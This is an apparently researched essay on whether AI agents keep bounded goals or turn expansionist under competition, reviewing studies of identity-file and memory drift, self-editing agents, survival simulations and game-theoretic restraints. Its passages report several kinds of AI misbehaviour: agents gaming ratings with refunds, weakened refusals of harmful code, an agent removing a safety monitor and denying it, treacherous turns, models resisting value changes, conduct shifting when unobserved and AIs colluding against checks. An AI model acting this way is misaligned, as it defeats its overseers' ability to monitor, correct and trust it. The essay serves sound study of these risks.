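Some agents keep a file that describes who they are and what they are for. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) presents an open-source design in which SOUL.md contains the agent's personality, values and limits on its behaviour, and MEMORY.md is a log that grows after every exchange. Users can read and edit both files. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a system for personal AI agents, notes that other agents and automated processes may also change a SOUL.md file. An agent called "code-reviewer" could gradually become a general assistant under the same name, and the system has no way of detecting this.

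Editing such a file can change behaviour at once, but restoring the old text may not reverse the change. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, gave an agent a cautious description of itself and then replaced it with a decisive one. A second model rated how decisive the agent's answers were on five problems, such as whether to pay a suspicious invoice. The rating rose from 2 to 7. While it had the decisive description, the agent also stored memories of users who preferred speed and confidence. When Tallam restored the cautious description but left the memories in place, the rating fell only to 5.4, so

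(5.4 − 2)/(7 − 2) = 0.68

or 68% of the change remained. The test was small, and the agent may simply have remembered what its users liked. Even so, someone who tried to identify bounded agents by reading their purpose files would have misjudged this one.

Memories can also weaken behaviour that a model learned in training. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a programming agent draw lessons from its own work on ordinary tasks over three rounds. Without any retraining, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% when it could see these lessons. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and not as rules raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

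In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's behavior changed suddenly after about 50 rounds. It granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent had adopted a new goal or learned a bad rule for pursuing its old one.

### Edits to code and weights

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that edits its own code. The agent studies records of its attempts at programming tasks, proposes an improvement and writes a modified version of itself. A separate program tests each version, keeps those that can still edit code and chooses which to build on. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the tasks in a standard test, up from 20%. A run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. With two versions in progress at a time, each took about eight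 hours and cost about $275.

The language model stayed the same throughout, and the agent could not edit the program that selected versions. The agent improved its tools and working methods, for example by viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or by making several attempts and picking the best. All of these changes served the researchers' goal of a higher test score.

Later systems loosen some of these limits. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the design so that the agent can also edit the mechanism that produces its improvements. Live-SWE-Agent, described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), changes its own tools while working on a task, so edits need not take hours.

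An improvement found by one agent can also help another. When Zhang and colleagues ran their agents on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model not used in the search, the original agent solved 19% of the tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5%. A rival with access to the code could therefore gain much of the benefit without running the two-week search. Plants rarely acquire traits from competing species this way, which helps keep their strategies distinct.

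*Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) describes targeted edits to a model's weights that steer an agent towards kind behaviour or towards selfishness and hostility, so whoever controls the weights could turn a restrained agent into an acquisitive one. Some models also change their own weights by training on data they generate. Shao and colleagues found that safety scores fell in every such model they tested. Extra safety training raised one model's score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its score before self-training.

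### Letting models choose their values

Two studies from November 2026 gave models more control over their values. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), six models repeatedly rewrote their own prompts in 54 runs, and in some runs they had complete freedom over the result. None developed values favouring deception, manipulation or harm. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, but they were already in the first version each model wrote, so the models mostly restated what they had started with. The study measured only what the models wrote. In more than 100 rounds, a judge could not tell GPT-4o's new version from the previous one.

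*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) gave different values to agents that were improving a problem-solving program. Some values raised the program's scores and others lowered them. When the agents could revise their values, the differences in scores shrank, because the worst performers improved and the best declined. The best would not have declined if the agents had successfully chosen their values for competitive advantage, so at least in this setting, freedom to revise values did not reliably lead to the best-performing ones.

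### Agents competing for resources

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a grid where they used energy at every step and died when they ran out. In the prompt, they told the agents that they could move, share energy, reproduce or kill another agent for its energy, but gave them no goal.

In populations of up to 60, agents behaved differently depending on the model they ran on. GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents shared less when they attacked more, which suggests that they switched between the two, although population totals cannot show whether the same individuals did both. GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had plenty of energy and the population limit stopped them from reproducing, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. An observer might have called the GPT-4.1-mini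 agents bounded and the GPT-4o agents expansionist, though nobody had given either group a goal.

Masumori and Ikegami put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no way to find more. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and both Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attacks to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, but left Gemini 2.5 Pro's at 50%.

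These percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, and a gap at least that large would appear about 8% of the time if the sentence had no effect.

Agents running on the same model used both restrained and acquisitive strategies, and scarcity and the wording of the prompt both seem to have caused the change. The effect of scarcity is hard to isolate because the rich and empty worlds also contained different numbers of agents. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as a survival instinct that models absorb from human writing. But if a single sentence can prevent most of the attacks, the model may instead be following whatever role the prompt suggests.

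Competition could also lead agents to rewrite their goals. *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It gave 25 agents personalities ranging from deeply helpful to ruthless and had them compete for water. Each agent had a profile listing its values, moral limits, personality and goals, which it could edit once it had accumulated enough important memories. In three runs of 40 time steps, only eight of 75 agents edited their profiles. The number fell from five to two to one as the amount of memory required rose, so the edits depended partly on how often agents had a chance to reflect.

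The few changes to moral limits that concerned other agents were towards restraint. Ruthless agents gained two limits protecting others in each of the two runs with lower memory requirements, and none in the third run. In one set of longer runs, nine of 25 agents changed their moral limits when water was easiest to keep, and four did when it was harder. Many agents died before they could reflect, so this difference does not show that scarcity makes goals more stable.

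Ng and colleagues stress that an edited profile is not evidence that an agent's values or conduct changed. All their agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, whose training favours helpful language. Seeing their old and current profiles together may also have encouraged the agents to describe some change.

Language models do not always respond to incentives as an evolving population would. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied every payoff in a game by the same factor. This scaling should make no difference to a rational player, and in a small population whose members copy successful neighbours, it favours those who never cooperate. But the five language models tested became more cooperative. A model of selection among fixed rules may therefore poorly predict how present agents behave, even if it correctly predicts which agents people will keep using.

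*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) measured how three types of agent, all running on the model Kimi-K2, fared against one another in games where players can read each other's programs. It then used a formula to calculate how the mix of types would change as successful types became more common. In one game, a single type tended to take over whatever the starting mix, which implies that the other two would decline when rare. This is close to an invasion test, but the agents could not switch types, and the population changes were only calculated.

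Selection also needs variety, and copies of one model may not differ much. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and Perszyk, 2026) compared how people and five language models chose which goals to pursue. People's choices differed from one another, but instances of the same model varied little.

### Do present models have final goals?

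In most of these experiments, the agent's goal is a sentence someone wrote. The arguments about why an agent would keep or rewrite its goal concern a more durable final goal, which the agent uses to judge proposed changes. Researchers disagree about whether present models have anything like this.

The trading agents moved from profit to low emissions when their operator edited the prompt. Three descriptions of this change predict the same trades, so the trades can't show whether the agents' goals changed. If their goal was whatever the prompt said, the operator replaced it immediately and without resistance. If their goal was to do what the operator wants, it stayed the same and they only switched strategy. They may also have had no lasting goal.

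*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reviews the disagreement over whether language models have goals and looks for evidence inside a model. Describing a system as having goals often helps people predict what it will do, but some philosophers hold that a real goal requires an internal representation. Critics add that models learn to imitate human language, so their talk of intentions proves little. The study found signals inside a model that represent the next step of a programming task, such as merging two sorted halves of a list. Activating such a signal could make the model carry out the same step in a different programming language. The signals encode more than particular strings of words, but they represent sub-goals, which the model drops once it completes the step.

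*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) gives evidence that models lack stable aims. It reports that models that had to keep to a target without stating it changed the target in 17% to more than 50% of turns, and that most models did so in every conversation. An agent with this weakness would need its goal in a prompt or a file, where others can edit it.

However, Arike and colleagues cite earlier work in which models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being prompted to. The programming agents that broke some constraints more readily than others also seem to have had preferences that did not come from their instructions. Training evidently leaves lasting tendencies, but it is much less clear that these form a final goal that a model would use to decide whether to rewrite itself.

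Selection can act on any behaviour that copies inherit, so lineages of models may compete even if the models have tendencies but no final goals. The theorem that realistic agents preserve their goals, however, applies only to agents that have a final goal. It gives no reason to expect a model without one to resist when a user, a rival or its own notes push it towards expansion.

### Which inputs have numbers

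The experiments roughly indicate how long switching takes. Agents that respond to a new instruction do so within a step, while producing a new version of an agent's code takes hours. A two-week search delays a lineage only once, because copies inherit the result. In the patch model, only a recurring delay hinders a switcher, so a one-time delay like this would be a weak barrier.

None of these studies measures the model's switching cost, which is how much the ability to switch slows an agent's spread. The $22,000 paid for one search is different, because it buys an improvement and doesn't slow the copies down afterwards. The studies partly measure how agents perform after a switch, through the holdings they failed to sell and the drift they inherited. There are no measurements of how often a former expander loses to a specialist in defence, or of how quickly resources fall vacant in a real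 market for AI services.

The figures also go out of date quickly. Most come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and drift under the same kind of pressure fell from large to almost none in about a year.

No one has measured how AI agents rewrite their final goals under competition, or how a rare agent that can switch multiplies among agents that cannot. An experiment could test both by introducing a few agents with editable goals into a large population with locked goals, letting all of them earn the computing power to copy themselves, and then repeating the test with the proportions reversed. Researchers would have to record each copy's lineage, the goal written in its file and its behavior, because a copy's written goal can differ from its ancestor's and its behavior may not match either one.

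## What could hold agents to a bounded strategy

Inheritance and development limit what most organisms can do. An oak seedling cannot become a grass, for example, so the trade-offs between species last without enforcement. An agent that can switch strategies stays restrained only while something makes expansion unattractive or impossible. People might punish expansion or keep control of agents' goals. Agents might make commitments that their rivals can check, and recognised property rights might remove the reward for reaching resources first.

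### Penalties

In the Hawk–Dove game with a prize worth 2, a lone Hawk among Doves earns 2 per contest, which is 1 more than the Doves average against each other. The Doves are safe if the expected penalty for playing Hawk, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection, is more than 1. A fine of 4 therefore works if the enforcer catches more than 25% of offences, and a fine of 10 works if it catches more than 10%.

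A weaker penalty still reduces aggression. With an injury of 4, as before, the balance between the strategies lies at

h = (1 − P)/2

where h is the share of Hawk play and P is the expected penalty. If the enforcer catches only 20% of offences and fines each one 4, P is 0.8 and Hawk play falls from 50% to 10%.

A rule that holds agents to a bounded strategy has to punish taking the prize as well as fighting for it. A switcher that recognises its opponents never fights, so a rule against fighting alone would not stop it from displacing the Doves.

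Penalties also change how agents behave without removing their ability to switch strategies. When enforcement lapses, flexible agents can return to playing Hawk at once, whereas a population of lifelong Doves would be safe until a Hawk arrived. Flexible agents may also behave differently when they are not being watched. Suppose an enforcer watches half of all contests and imposes a fine of 4 for every offence it sees. The expected penalty per offence is then 2, twice what is needed. But an agent that can tell which contests are being watched can play Hawk only in the others and never be fined.

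A fixed fine stops working as the prize grows, because the lone Hawk gains half the prize's value. If the prize is worth 20, the Hawk gains 10, so a fine of 4 does not deter anyone, even if detection is certain.

The enforcer must also be strong enough to collect its fines. Suppose it wins a dispute over one with a probability equal to its share of the two sides' combined resources. With a fine of 4 and a 30% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 1.2 for an agent with almost no resources compared with the enforcer. The penalty drops below 1 once the agent has more than a fifth of the enforcer's resources. An agent that starts with 1% of those resources and doubles every month gets there in four to five months. Doubling the detection rate to 60% raises that threshold to 1.4 times the enforcer's resources, but the agent reaches it less than three months later.

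An agent that expects to outgrow its enforcer can obey until it does. AI safety researchers call this a treacherous turn. In Miller and colleagues' story, the programmers raise this possibility with their paperclip maximiser. Penalties therefore restrain agents in the long run only if the enforcer grows as fast as they do, or acts against their growth while they are still small.

### Commitments that rivals can read

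Agents might keep to a bounded strategy without an enforcer if each could check what the others were going to do. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it acts. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs to the player in each row:

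| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

Here, cooperating can represent staying within bounds, and defecting can represent expanding at the other player's expense. In the ordinary game, a player earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the opponent does, so both players defect and earn nothing.

CliqueBot is a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets 0 at best, so neither has a reason to change. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) cites four works that contain this program, the earliest from 1984. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because a player facing a program that always defects cannot do better than 0.

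CliqueBot is fragile because adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) used mathematical logic to build programs that can cooperate with differently written ones but never with an opponent that defects. DupocBot, a later program of this kind, searches for a proof of limited length that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects.

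Two DupocBots will cooperate if they search far enough, even though each is waiting for proof that the other will cooperate. The logician Martin Löb showed that a system that can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable can also prove the statement itself. This applies to the statement that both bots cooperate, because if a proof of it existed, both would find it and cooperate.

The same reasoning can work against cooperation. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous, because a proof of defection would also make itself true. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, so CupodBot gets −1. Two developers who both wanted cooperation could therefore still write commitments that fail to produce it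 when their agents meet.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight programs in which the more successful ones became more common. All the populations they sampled ended in full cooperation. Some ended up with only DupocBots, but most also contained a tit-for-tat program and one that always cooperates.

These mixtures do not coexist stably, because every member earns 2 whatever the proportions. If DupocBots drift below a third of a population that otherwise contains only unconditional cooperators, a program that always defects earns more than 2 and can invade. While it is present, it exploits the unconditional cooperators but not the DupocBots, so the unconditional cooperators lose ground to the DupocBots. They can disappear, like the Doves that switchers replaced, even though cooperative behaviour survives.

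### Hidden mechanisms and partial observers

Readable code can commit an agent to a strategy only if the code that rivals read is the code that runs. Duclaux and colleagues prove that readable code adds nothing if both players can always substitute a program that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently. In that case, when neither player randomises, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the game without readable code. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

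A hidden mechanism for switching back is one such substitution. In the story by Miller and colleagues, the AI that rewrote its goal to reassure its programmers later worries that its earlier self may have planted one. Its earlier self might also have falsified its memories, so it spends considerable computing power searching its own code. A rival would find it even harder to rule out such a mechanism.

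Testing an agent's behaviour can partly replace reading its code, but as Duclaux and colleagues note, tests deter misbehaviour only in situations the agent cannot distinguish from a test. Language models are also far harder to read than a ten-line program. In one experiment described earlier, an agent's purpose file was cautious again, but its memories kept its answers decisive. Duclaux and colleagues hope that research into the internal computations of language models will make these models easier to verify.

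Verification does not have to be perfect, though. In another set of simulations, programs received only a blurred signal of which opponent they faced. Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent that the signal removed. Programs that had to be 80% confident before cooperating always ended in mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, and in full cooperation at 0.48. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency to cooperate.

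Some rivals may see more than others. Suppose that a share s of an agent's rivals can read its code and cooperate only if it will cooperate with them, while the rest cannot read it and act the same way regardless. Compared with always defecting, always cooperating earns the agent 2 more from each reader and 1 less from each of the others. The commitment pays if

2s > 1 − s

so more than a third of its rivals must be able to read it. The agent could do better still by cooperating with readers and defecting against everyone else. Readers would see this in its code, but those who care only about how it treats them would go on cooperating. Bounded agents with no means of inspection would then have no protection.

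Duclaux and colleagues studied openness between agents because it can also be dangerous. Developers often use one AI to check another, and two AIs that can read each other may cooperate against the people who rely on those checks. Expansionist agents, like bounded ones, could use readable commitments to hold a coalition together.

### Goals that someone else holds

A developer might instead deny the agent control over its goal. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. This holds an agent to a bounded strategy if the agent adopts the goal it is given, cannot change or get around that goal, and answers to people who want the agent to stay bounded.

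The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The company revised it in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five values behind the rules, starting with faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

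Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this hierarchy essentially unchanged from the old text. The new text adds a section instructing models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and a note instructing them not to get around a prohibition by delegating. If a satisficer were forbidden to maximise, the note would also forbid it to build a maximiser to do its work.

An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) barred models from adopting goals such as self-preservation or accumulating computing power, and allowed them to consider these things only as a means of following instructions. It also prohibited them from acquiring resources, creating sub-agents or modifying themselves unless an applicable instruction explicitly authorised it.

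Under rules like these, an agent cannot decide to expand, but its operator can make that decision. The archive agent would stay on two servers while it worked for a cautious library, but the same model could buy data centres for a firm that told it to. Competition then acts on the operators, and the relevant unit that switches strategies is the firm together with its agents.

Stated rules are also only a target. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. One of several reasons OpenAI gives for such gaps is that a model can produce the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

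Even if OpenAI's models followed every rule in the Spec, other developers' models would not have to. Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, in Mowshowitz's account, emphasises character and virtue more than rules of action. An operator who finds one developer's limits inconvenient can choose another developer or retrain a model whose weights are public.

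In its 2025 text, OpenAI gave application developers wide latitude, trusting that those who imposed overly restrictive rules on their users would be less competitive. OpenAI would face the same pressure if its models were more restrained than its rivals' and customers wanted expansion. If two developers start with equal shares of a market, and the stricter one grows by 20% a year while the other grows by 30%, the stricter one's share falls to 31% after ten years. It can avoid this by loosening its rules, which is much faster than evolving a new trait.

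### Property in resources nobody has reached

Selection at the frontier favours the fastest colonists because each site goes to whoever gets there first. Hanson explicitly assumes this first-come rule, arguing that property rights in unclaimed sites would be hard to enforce against colonists travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. A system that settled ownership in advance would remove the reward for speed.

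Suppose two agents want a site worth 10, and racing for it uses up 3. If neither races, each has an even chance of getting the site and expects 5. If one races, it ends up with 7 and the other gets nothing. If both race, each expects 2. Racing is better for each agent whatever the other does, so both race and expect 2 instead of 5.

Now suppose a lottery assigns the site before anyone sets out, and a court enforces the result with probability e. If its rival holds back, an agent expects 7 − 5e from racing and 5 from holding back. If its rival races, it expects 2 from racing and 5e from holding back. In both cases it does better to hold back if e is above 40%.

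A rule that recognises the first settler of a site as its owner is also a property rule, but it rewards agents for racing to settle.

Secure ownership would let bounded agents keep the sites they hold, but it would not help them recover sites they had lost. Stable coexistence also depends on who receives vacant sites. If these go to the highest bidder, expansionists will probably get most of them. Suppose instead that a tenth of each kind's sites fall vacant each year, and a rule gives half of all vacant sites to each kind. A kind that holds only 10% of all sites would then lose 1% of the total in a year and receive 5%, so it would recover. This rule would give each kind an advantage when it is rare, as the invasion test requires.

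Agents that can copy themselves or rewrite their goals could exploit such a rule. If it gave every agent an equal share, an expansionist with 99 copies would collect 99 shares. If it reserved sites for bounded agents, expansionists could adopt bounded goals until they qualified and then change back. The rule would have to allocate by owner or lineage instead of by the number of agents or their current goals.

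Distance makes property harder to enforce. If a colonist seizes a site ten light-years from its owner, the owner learns of it ten years later, and help takes at least another ten years to arrive. The faster colony in the earlier frontier example launches its next probe after twenty years, so the colonist's descendants could already be on their way to another site. A data centre on Earth has a registered owner, a power supply and a court within reach, so property is a more realistic restraint on AI agents here than on colonists in space.

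### Would competition wear the restraints down?

None of these restraints has to be perfect. In the examples, the thresholds were 25% for detection, a third for readership and 40% for enforcement. Weak restraints can also work in combination. If inspectors catch 15% of offences and rivals who read each other's code independently catch 15%, together they catch almost 28%, which is enough with a fine of 4, although neither is enough alone. Governments and companies also still control the chips and electricity that agents need, so they would start with strong leverage for enforcement.

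The opposing argument is that enforcement uses up resources. A group that pays for inspectors and courts has less left for growth than a rival that doesn't, and its members have a reason to relax the rules a little whenever the rival gains. Miller and colleagues describe an extreme version, hyper-competition, in which an AI that gives up any advantage dies.

Erosion might also be hard to notice. In the simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, a tiny loss of transparency could end cooperation completely, so someone watching only the agents' behaviour would have had no warning. This sharp threshold depends on which answer one assumes to an open question in logic about the length of certain proofs. Under the other answer, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but there is no single threshold. Fines fail more gradually, because a little Hawk play appears as soon as the expected penalty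 drops below 1.

Much of the argument for erosion assumes that some rivals are outside the rules. If every developer and operator pays for the same enforcement, none of them falls behind the others by doing so. One large developer or country that stays out restores the pressure on everyone else. The rules also have to reach everyone early. In the growing-agent example, an enforcer with a 30% detection rate had to act before the agent reached a fifth of the enforcer's size. If the last holdout adopts the rules only after its agents have grown, they may be impossible to enforce.

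There is little evidence yet of whether developers' rules are becoming stricter or looser. The October 2026 Model Spec added the section on accepting oversight and shutdown, but according to Mowshowitz it also lets users override the rule on limiting side effects, which nobody could override before.
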